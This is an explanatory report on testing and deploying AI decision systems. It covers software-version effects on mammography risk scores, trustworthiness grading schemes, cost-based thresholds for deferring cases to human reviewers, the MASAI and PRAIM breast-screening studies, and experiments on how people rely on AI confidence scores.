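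The number of cancers found between screenings that scored 10 stayed nearly the same after the update, which raised 23 of these cancers to 10 and lowered 24 from it. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to 10 and 11 fell below it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had rated the suspicion of cancer as at least intermediate.

An update can also change what a score means. The meaning of a score of 10, the highest, hardly changed. About 5.4 per cent of examinations with that score had a cancer found at screening under the old version and 5.5 per cent under the new one. The meaning of a score of 1, the lowest, may have changed considerably. Under the old version, 14 of 14,347 examinations with that score had a cancer of either kind, or about one in 1,000. Under the new version, two of 10,563 did, or about one in 5,300. The numbers of cancers are small, so the ratio between these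 rates is uncertain, but a clinic with a special rule for the lowest score would apply it to a quarter fewer women after the update.

Before switching versions, a buyer should run the old and new ones side by side on its own past cases, look at the cases that change as well as the totals, and set its thresholds again. Trial findings also do not automatically apply to other versions. The Swedish MASAI trial, for example, used version 1.7, but a clinic may have installed version 2.1.

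### Catalogues, standards and the single grade

Several organisations have tried to turn such checks into a procedure. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the AI Assessment Catalog of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the assessor first asks how much harm a failure could do. The developer then analyses the risks, sets objectives with criteria for meeting them, and documents measures for the data, the AI component, its surroundings and its operation. The reliability dimension treats ordinary cases, robustness, error interception, uncertainty estimation and change over time separately. Poretschkin and colleagues stress that the criteria depend heavily on the application,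 so the catalogue cannot set one pass mark for all systems.

International standards mainly provide a shared vocabulary. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts an existing software-quality model to AI, adding properties such as robustness and users' ability to intervene. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, including terms, measures and management. These standards help a buyer and a vendor agree on what to measure, but a hospital still has to decide how many missed cases of sepsis it can accept.

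Confiance.ai, a French programme with industrial partners such as Thales, has tried to combine test results into an overall grade. In the method described in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023), the assessor arranges the desired properties in a tree, finds a measure for each, converts every measure to a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the values. Mattioli and colleagues concede that trustworthiness can't be measured in the strict sense that length can. As of 2023, they had not finished the last step, combining the values.

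An overall grade can hide the property that fails. A system that scores 0.95 on five properties and 0.20 on robustness still averages 0.825. A weighted sum has the same defect, and Mattioli and colleagues criticise it for treating the properties as independent. They prefer the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of properties as well as to single ones. If accuracy alone is worth 0.3, robustness alone 0.3, and the two together 1, a system with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for robustness gets 0.2 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.41, where a simple average would give 0.55.

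This reduces the problem, but someone still has to choose the weights behind the grade, and a reader who sees only 0.41 can't tell which property is weak. Using the lowest value as the grade would expose the weakness, but one badly measured property could then give a good system a low grade. Buyers choosing between systems do need some way to trade one property against another. In a sensitive setting, it is safer to set a minimum for each essential property first, reject any system that misses one, and combine scores only to compare the rest.

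Yorke found that British and European policy documents leave many of these choices to the organisations themselves, and proposes a short written record in place of a grade. The record would include the intended use, the version and set-up tested, the cases left out, the changes in individual answers, the rule for sending outputs to review, and anything untested. No one has yet studied whether such records lead to better decisions.

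## When should a system decide alone, and when should it hand the case to a person?

Once tests have shown how often a system is wrong, an organisation has to choose which outputs to act on and which to pass to a person. The right confidence threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much time and money a review takes and how often the reviewer is wrong, so a round number such as 90 per cent won't always be suitable.

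### A rule from costs

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the study of this choice to Chow's 1970 analysis of when a recognition system should decline to answer. Chow assigned a penalty to declining. In a sensitive setting, where declined cases go to a person, the penalty covers both the time that person takes and the mistakes they make.

Let p be the chance that the system's output is right, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review and e the reviewer's error rate. If the system decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it defers, the expected cost is c + eL. The system should decide when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

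p > 1 − e − c/L.

Suppose an error costs 1,000, a review costs 20 and reviewers err 5 per cent of the time. The threshold for deciding alone is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93, where either choice has an expected cost of 70. If an error costs 10,000, the threshold rises to 0.948. As the stakes rise further, the price of the review matters less, and the threshold approaches but never exceeds 0.95, the reviewer's accuracy. By this calculation, high stakes alone do not justify a human review. If the system is right 97 per cent of the time on some type of case and the reviewer 95 per cent, a referral adds errors as well as expense.

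*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that lets the penalty for declining vary from case to case. If an error has a penalty of 1 and declining case x has a penalty of c(x), the system declines when the most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c(x) or less. In the example, c(x) is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

The rule needs well-calibrated scores. If the system claims 0.93 but is right only 88 per cent of the time, each such case costs 120 on average, while a review would have cost 70. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, and that later researchers found his rule performed poorly when the probabilities were badly estimated. Those researchers proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer.

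*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a score only needs to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, cases with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 get the same treatment. A tester who can audit only a limited number of cases should therefore choose many with scores near the threshold, where a small error can change who decides.

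One kind of mistake is often worse than the other. Suppose missing a cancer counts as a loss of 10,000, a false alarm as 500, and a referral as 60, including the reviewer's likely mistakes. If q is the chance of cancer, the expected loss is 10,000q for clearing the patient and 500(1 − q) for flagging her. The system should clear her alone only if q is below 0.6 per cent, and flag her alone only if q is above 88 per cent. A patient with a 2 per cent chance of cancer therefore goes to a doctor, even though the system is 98 per cent sure she is healthy. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) addresses the harder case in which nobody can state these losses, and limits the share of deferrals separately for each class.

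### What the rule assumes

Most importantly, the reviewer's error rate must be estimated from the cases the system refers, which are usually harder than average for people too. Suppose reviewers err on 5 per cent of all files but 12 per cent of referred ones. The threshold should then be 0.86. If an agency keeps it at 0.93, it will refer a file on which the system is 90 per cent reliable, even though the expected cost is 140 with review and 100 if the system decides alone.

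To measure how often reviewers get referred files wrong, the agency has to establish the true answer for a sample of those files and compare it with what reviewers decided under normal conditions. If reviewers normally see the system's suggestion, they should also see it in the test, since it may sway them.

The rule also requires someone to put a price on harm. Any threshold implies a monetary cost for a wrongful debt, even if the agency refuses to state one. If a review costs 20 and an error costs 1,000, the agency is willing to pay for up to 50 reviews to prevent one error. Stating the ratio this way makes it easier for outsiders to dispute.

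Another assumption is that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each error. That is reasonable for scattered mistakes but not for a fault like Robodebt's income averaging, which affected thousands of people at once. A threshold applied to single cases doesn't protect against a fault that many cases share, so the organisation also needs the audits and monitoring described earlier.

Finally, the probability p means little for a case unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot separate the possible answers, from novelty rejection, where the case is too unfamiliar. The cost rule handles ambiguity, but novelty requires an out-of-distribution detector like the one described earlier. A detector that ignores the model's output rarely catches ambiguous cases that look familiar, so a well-designed system needs both the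 rule and the detector.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without deferring to a person. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores separate correct decisions from errors well, also lowers the error rate among the cases the system decides. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage.

The table shows the points on this curve for the agency in the earlier example that audited 1,000 decisions. The total cost assumes that reviewers err 5 per cent of the time and that each review costs 20.

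| Cases the system decides | Coverage | Error rate on those cases | Total cost if an error costs 1,000 | Total cost if an error costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Scored 0.95 | 50% | 10.0% | 85,000 | 25,000 |
| Scored 0.80 or more | 80% | 17.5% | 154,000 | 34,000 |
| All | 100% | 22.0% | 220,000 | 44,000 |

If an error costs 1,000, the agency should send every file to an officer, because even its best group is below the 0.93 threshold. A manager who took the score of 0.95 at face value would automate half the files and lose 15,000. If an error costs 200, the threshold is 0.85, and it is cheapest to let the system decide the top half.

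A vendor can make almost any system look accurate by reporting its error rate at very low coverage, so buyers should compare systems at the same coverage or compare the whole curves. Hendrickx and colleagues also measure the share of cases that the system either accepts and gets right or rejects and would have got wrong. For the agency, this share is 62 per cent at half coverage, 74 per cent at 80 per cent coverage and 78 per cent with no deferral. The share is highest under full automation, the most expensive choice in the table, because the measure gives an unnecessary review the same weight as an uncaught error, which is seldom appropriate in a sensitive setting.

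A risk-coverage curve also doesn't measure how well reviewers handle the cases referred to them. Two systems with identical curves can produce different results in use if people handle the cases referred by one system better than those referred by the other.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer considers the person's strengths as well as the machine's. Suppose the system is 90 per cent likely to be right about each of two files, an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 20. The first file depends on faint handwriting, which officers read correctly 85 per cent of the time. The expected cost is 170 if an officer reviews it and 100 if the system decides. The second depends on a family situation that officers judge correctly 99 per cent of the time, so the expected cost of a review falls to 30. The system should therefore decide the first file and refer the second, whereas any single confidence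 threshold would treat them the same way.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a model for this. Each training case needs the right answer and the answer that the expert gave. The model has one extra output, "defer", which competes with the ordinary answers for a share of the total score of 1. In its basic form the training penalty for one case is

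−ln(score of the right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × ln(score of "defer").

The first term is the ordinary penalty for training a classifier. The second rewards the model for giving weight to "defer" on the kinds of case the expert gets right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the average penalty gives each answer a score proportional to its true probability, and "defer" a score proportional to the expert's chance of being right. If the best answer has a probability of 0.70 and the expert is right 90 per cent of the time on such cases, the scores are 0.70/1.90 = 0.37 and 0.90/1.90 = 0.47, so the model defers. Mozannar and Sontag call their penalty consistent because it leads the model to defer exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. A developer can adjust the penalty to account for the cost of a review.

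CoDoC, a system Google DeepMind and its partners published in 2023, applied a similar idea to medical images without retraining the diagnostic model. It used past cases with known outcomes to learn whether the model or the clinician had been more reliable in each range of the model's score. Its tests used historical data, so they could not show how clinicians would behave once they knew the system was choosing their cases.

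These methods need records of what people decided before they saw the machine's answer, on cases whose true outcome is known. Few agencies keep such records. A model fitted to last year's staff may also misjudge this year's, because people change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance shifts over time, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a changing pool of experts. Most organisations could take the simpler step of measuring reviewers' error rates separately for a few broad types of case and setting a threshold for each type.

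### The Swedish trial

Breast screening has produced the best evidence on dividing work between a system and people. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a risk score could show which examinations need a second reader. A radiologist still read every examination, so the system never decided alone.

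Between April 2021 and December 2022, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, as they report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the examinations that Transpara, the program discussed in the previous section, scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. If Transpara failed to produce a score, the examination went to standard double reading.

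The radiologists saw the score while reading. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to switch the marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women in the top 1 per cent of expected risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of that group, so they were not just following the score.

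*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result after two years, the number of interval cancers (cancers found between screening rounds). The table combines both publications and takes its interval cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

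| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
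| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no more false alarms. This is strong evidence that the second reading was doing little good for most women. A German study helps to explain why. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a version of Transpara that, according to the manufacturer, uses the same algorithm as MASAI. Of 15,356 women, 1,223 had a score of 10, and 102 of the 115 cancers were among them. That is about 83 cancers per 1,000 examinations with a score of 10 and 0.9 per 1,000 with a lower score. The average radiologist missed nearly a quarter of the cancers. If that share is the same for both groups, a second reading could find up to 20 more cancers per 1,000 examinations with a score of 10, but only about one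 more per 5,000 with a lower score.

The result on interval cancers is weaker than much of the coverage suggests. ecancer and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* both report 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The researchers designed the trial to show that the new procedure was not more than 20 per cent worse. The trial narrowly met that standard, but it did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

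The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Over the whole period, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although the women had been assigned at random. AI-supported screening probably caught some of the 65 extra cancers years before they would have caused symptoms. Others may never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were treated without benefit. Either kind raises sensitivity without reducing the number of missed cancers. If the AI group had matched the other group's overall cancer rate, its 82 interval cancers would have implied a sensitivity of about 77 per cent. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early, non-invasive cancer, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez (2026) observes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial's analyses did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

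MASAI also changed two things at once. The score determined how many radiologists read each examination, and the radiologists used the score and marks to help them read it. The trial therefore can't show how much of the extra detection came from the marks, or whether a programme could safely use the triage without them.

The trial's setting was also favourable, with one make of mammography machine, one AI system, and 16 radiologists, all but two of whom had more than five years' experience of screening. A single reader with less experience may miss more. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, 13 cancers had a score below 10, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. One had a score of only 2. Radiologists found all 13 by double reading, but under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have read each mammogram.

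Even the workload varies from place to place. A score of 10 is a rank, not a probability. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, the developer calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. But the share with a score of 10 was 7.2 per cent in MASAI, 8.0 per cent in Lehnen and colleagues' study and 10.1 per cent in the Norwegian data discussed earlier. A clinic therefore has to check how the threshold affects its own patients, though installing the software may well be easy. Lund University quotes Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, as saying that the bar for starting is rather low because a clinic in principle only has to integrate the software into its existing systems, but in ecancer's report she also asks for caution and continuous monitoring.

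### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of a different division of labour in ordinary practice. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, with or without the Vara MG program. Employees of Vara, the company that makes the program, co-wrote the paper.

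The program gave a result only when its confidence was high. One model, which the developers had tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, tagged over half of all examinations as normal. Another, tuned to avoid false alarms, picked out the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This is close to the rule for cases where one kind of error is worse than the other, which sets one threshold for clearing a case and another for flagging it, except that radiologists still made every decision.

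After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was slightly lower with the program, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

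The main weakness is that nobody assigned the women at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the program for each examination after they could see the "normal" tag. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for difficult images. The comparison group therefore contained more suspicious examinations, and so more cancers, than it would have under random assignment.

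Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with the program, based on the radiologists involved and the tag, and gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without it. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8 per cent, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. The direction of the adjustment makes sense, and further checks gave similar results. But no adjustment can account for factors the researchers did not record, such as something in the image that made a radiologist uneasy.

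*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem across the field. Five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, together showed 22 per cent more cancers detected with AI (confidence interval 8 to 37). Three randomised or paired trials showed 13 per cent more, with an interval from 17 per cent fewer to 55 per cent more. We would expect the non-randomised studies to show a larger and more precise gain if selection had inflated their results, so Ciurescu and colleagues base their conclusions on the randomised evidence. They support using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

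PRAIM offers a hint about full automation, because Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent, while detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without the program. The loss in detection looks small because radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group.

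But those 20 include only the cancers that somebody noticed. In the comparison group, radiologists working without the AI viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the program would have tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, against 0.13 in the AI group. The numbers are small and selection may explain the gap, but the tag may also have led radiologists to look less carefully. PRAIM had no data yet on interval cancers, which would help to show which explanation is right. Before a programme leaves some examinations unread, it needs a randomised trial of that practice with several years of follow-up.

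### Unequal effects

Deferral can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when it makes the system more accurate overall. In an invented example, a benefits system handles 1,000 claimants with steady pay and 1,000 with irregular pay. Without deferral, it is right for 900 of the first group and 800 of the second. Once the agency sets a confidence threshold, the system decides 800 steady-pay cases and gets 776 right (97 per cent). It decides only 300 irregular-pay cases and gets 234 right (78 per cent), because its confidence scores don't separate right from wrong answers well for that group. The accuracy gap among automated decisions has grown from 10 to 19 percentage points.

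The final effect depends on how accurate the officers are. If they are right in 95 per cent of the referred cases, 96.6 per cent of steady-pay claimants and 89.9 per cent of irregular-pay claimants get a correct decision, and the gap shrinks to under 7 points. If officers are right in only 80 per cent of the referred irregular-pay cases, the irregular-pay figure falls to 79.4 per cent and the gap grows to 17 points. An agency therefore has to measure accuracy for each group both over the automated cases and over all cases, including those that officers decide.

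Delay also affects some groups more than others. In the example, 70 per cent of people with irregular pay wait for an officer, against 20 per cent of people with steady pay. For someone who needs rent money, a correct decision after six weeks may do as much harm as a wrong one that the agency quickly reverses. The agency could include the delay in the cost of a review, c, which would lower the threshold, but people who would otherwise have waited would then get more of the system's mistakes. Better data on irregular earners, or more officers, would shorten waits without adding mistakes.

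Deferral can also narrow gaps between groups if the developer designs it to. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) cites Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who proposed learning to defer as a way to improve fairness as well as accuracy. Deferral can improve fairness only where the reviewers treat the disadvantaged group well.

The screening studies offer at best partial evidence on whether the score works equally well for different groups of women. MASAI's gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, and PRAIM found higher detection in every subgroup by age, density and screening round, though several results were uncertain. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, even though up to 35 per cent of eligible women were of immigrant background, so it can't show whether the score sent some racial or ethnic groups to a single reader more often than their risk justified.

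### Reviewers' time and the hard cases

A threshold also affects how many cases staff must review. If a system handles 10,000 cases a week and defers 10 per cent, staff need to clear 1,000. If a change in the applicants raises the share to 15 per cent, the backlog grows by 500 cases a week, even if the threshold stays the same. When Lehnen and colleagues used Transpara as a third reader, the number of cases for the radiologists' joint meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the meeting found ten more cancers. Finding those cancers may justify the extra reviews, but staff need time to do them.

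If the agency has too few reviewers, it should rank cases by how much a review is expected to save. Under the original costs, reviewing a case that the system has a 60 per cent chance of getting right saves 400 − 70 = 330, while reviewing one at 90 per cent saves 30. An officer should therefore review the 60 per cent case first, and the other may get no review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies deferral to experts with limited capacity.

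Overload also raises the reviewers' error rate, which lowers the threshold. If tired officers err 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, the threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.88, and the system should decide more cases alone. An agency that responds to every worrying case by deferring more can therefore make worse decisions. But lowering the threshold because staff are exhausted also hides the staff shortage, and the agency should at least compare the extra errors with the cost of hiring.

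Removing the easy cases saves less time than their number suggests. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Leaving the tagged ones unread would have removed 59 per cent of the AI group's examinations but only about 46 per cent of the reading time. The remaining work would also have been more demanding, so a manager who expected radiologists to read as many examinations per hour as before would risk mistakes.

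Bainbridge's argument about lost practice suggests that people who see only hard cases would get worse at them. That is not certain in screening, because radiologists would also see cancer more often and so be more likely to expect it. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations overall but nearly 16 per 1,000 among those not tagged "normal". Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk score partly because they hoped that knowing where cancers are common would make radiologists more alert there and less prone to false alarms elsewhere.

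A practical compromise is to mix the files from a random audit, like the one described earlier, into reviewers' normal workload without marking them. If the sample is 5 per cent of the cases that the system would have decided alone, reviewing it takes a modest amount of time and staff keep seeing ordinary files. The agency also learns how often its reviewers are wrong on easy cases and can compare that with their error rate on referred ones.

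## Do people rely on AI more sensibly when they see its confidence?

A system that refers a case to an officer or a doctor often includes a suggestion and a confidence score. Designers hope that people will follow the suggestions with high scores and question those with low scores. In experiments, people do tend to respond this way, but their final decisions often get no better. Whether decisions improve depends largely on whether people have information the system lacks, and whether they ever find out that it was wrong.

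### Measuring appropriate reliance

A simple measure of reliance is how often people end up agreeing with right advice, but this includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for one answer before the advice and another after it. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two rates:

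right advice adopted = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

wrong advice resisted = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Later experiments, such as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), use the same definitions.

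Suppose an officer decides 100 yes-or-no files, sees the system's advice on each and decides again.

| First answer | Advice | Files | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her final answer agrees with correct advice in 70 of 80 files, or 88 per cent, but she adopts only 15 of the 25 pieces of advice that could have corrected her, or 60 per cent. She resists 12 of the 15 that could have misled her, or 80 per cent. Her accuracy rises from 70 to 82 per cent, just above the system's 80. She therefore meets the condition Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance, that the joint result must beat both the person alone and the system alone.

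Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who follows all advice adopts 100 per cent of the right advice but resists none of the wrong, while someone who tosses a coin whenever she disagrees with the system scores 50 per cent on both. The two rates add up to about 100 per cent for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. The officer's add up to 140 per cent.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right 86 per cent of the time in testing, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right only half the time, so that everyone would see enough wrong advice. Half the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. Participants who saw the highlights adopted 39 per cent of right advice, compared with 30 per cent for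 those who didn't, and resisted 69 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 72 per cent.

Without highlights, participants followed 30 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong advice, so they mostly kept their own answers. These similar rates suggest that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues read the 72 per cent of wrong advice resisted as a sign that they could. With highlights, participants followed 39 per cent of the right advice and 31 per cent of the wrong, a small improvement in telling the two apart. Even that improvement is uncertain, because the rise in right advice followed was only borderline significant, and the data are compatible with a fall of about ten points in the share of wrong advice resisted.

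### Why a trust questionnaire measures something else

After the task, participants rated statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, although people with highlights had adopted nine percentage points more of the right advice. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, so reliance can change without trust changing. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

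Trust ratings can also fail to reflect large differences in performance. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people who saw probabilities answered 47 per cent of questions correctly and rated their trust in the AI at 4.00 out of 5. People who saw written explanations answered 72.5 per cent correctly and rated their trust at 4.45, but the difference in trust was not significant.

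People also misjudge how well they have done with an AI's help. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model to solve logic problems from a law-school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people normally do without one, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. If an agency asks staff whether a new display has helped them, they may therefore say yes even if their decisions have not improved.

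### Scores change reliance more than results

For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy recruited 72 online workers to predict people's incomes. Each worker saw eight facts about a person from American census data, such as age, occupation and years of education, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they did 40 more, first alone and then with a model's help. Half the workers saw a well-calibrated confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

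Workers who did not see the model's confidence scores relied on it about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores relied on it much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, even in versions of the task where they had to hand over the decision without seeing the prediction. Designers want this pattern of reliance, but showing the scores did not significantly improve accuracy.

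Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of complementary knowledge. The workers alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, but the same cases were hard for both. When the model was confident, most workers already agreed with it, so seeing its confidence score could change few answers. When the model was unsure, the workers' own judgement was no better. Suppose a model is right in 55 per cent of its doubtful cases. A worker who is right in 52 per cent of those cases would lose three percentage points of accuracy by relying on her own judgement instead, whereas a specialist who is right in 80 per cent would gain 25.

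The researchers tried to give some workers an advantage by removing marital status from one version of the model and telling these workers that they could see it but the model could not. This advantage made no significant difference, perhaps because removing marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 per cent. Extra information helps a reviewer only if it bears on the cases the system gets wrong.

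In live trivia matches, by contrast, people and AI together did better than either did alone. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teamed 23 experienced players with 16 AI systems built on language models, and used questions written so that people and AI would have different strengths. Teams answered once, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then answered again.

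Confidence scores contributed little to the trivia players' gains from working with AI. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose the answer worked about as well as chance. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. The players had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer. Zhang's workers had little knowledge to add and did not gain from working with the AI, even though its confidence scores were good. The trivia players, who knew a lot, gained despite poor confidence scores. This suggests that an agency should find out what knowledge its staff can add to the system's before it spends much on displaying confidence.

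### Learning what a score is worth

People who work with a system for months might learn to correct its confidence scores in their heads. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 online participants. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's confidence score and its judgement of which colour had the most dots. The participant said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

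The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores meant something different in each. In the standard group, a score above 50 per cent usually meant that the AI was right. The overconfident AI gave higher scores throughout, so people did best by believing it only when its score was above about 75 per cent. For the underconfident AI, the best cut-off was about 25 per cent. In the last group the scores were reversed, so a high score meant that the AI was probably wrong.

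| Scores | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People facing the overconfident AI believed 62 per cent of its wrong answers at first and 19 per cent by the end, when they were doing as well as the standard group. Reversed scores were much harder to learn from. In the group that saw them, 44 per cent of people failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups. Failing to learn meant that a person's accuracy over the last 20 trials was no higher than 60 per cent.

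Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far someone believes the AI whatever its score. Sensitivity, w, is how much a change in the score changes that belief. If c is the score and v is the person's belief that the AI is right, then

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c)).

Developers use this formula, known as Platt scaling, to correct raw scores, but here it describes how users interpret the scores they see. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so people read a score of 50 per cent as 65 per cent and a score of 90 per cent as 89 per cent.

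Feedback then moves both quantities. Let g be 1 if the AI turned out to be right and 0 if it was wrong. The surprise is g − v, and after each trial

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × (g − v)

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × (g − v) × ln(c/(1 − c)).

Suppose the overconfident AI reports 90 per cent confidence and is wrong. The person had put the chance that it was right at 0.89, so the surprise is −0.89. In this group, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and 0.05 for sensitivity (w). Baseline trust therefore drops from 0.60 to 0.19, while sensitivity drops only from 0.69 to 0.59. The person will now treat a reported 50 per cent as 55 per cent and a reported 90 per cent as 82 per cent. Over the 50 trials, the group's average baseline trust fell to −1.9 and its sensitivity rose to almost 3, so people ended up dismissing middling confidence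 scores and believing very high ones.

When scores are reversed, w has to become negative, so people must give up the assumption that confidence is a good sign. Those who learned to do this reached an average w of −2.15, while those who didn't ended near zero, meaning they had stopped using the score.

### When feedback is rare or late

In this model, people learn only when they find out whether the AI was right, which can take years with a loan. If a caseworker learns the outcome of one file in 20, she needs 1,000 files to get the 50 outcomes that participants received in about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that they did not test delayed or missing feedback, which they expect would make learning harder.

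The scores were also more informative than most real confidence scores. Someone who used them perfectly would have judged correctly whether the AI was right 97 per cent of the time. People learn less from each outcome when the scores are weaker, so a new version of the system may change what the scores mean before staff have learned the old meaning.

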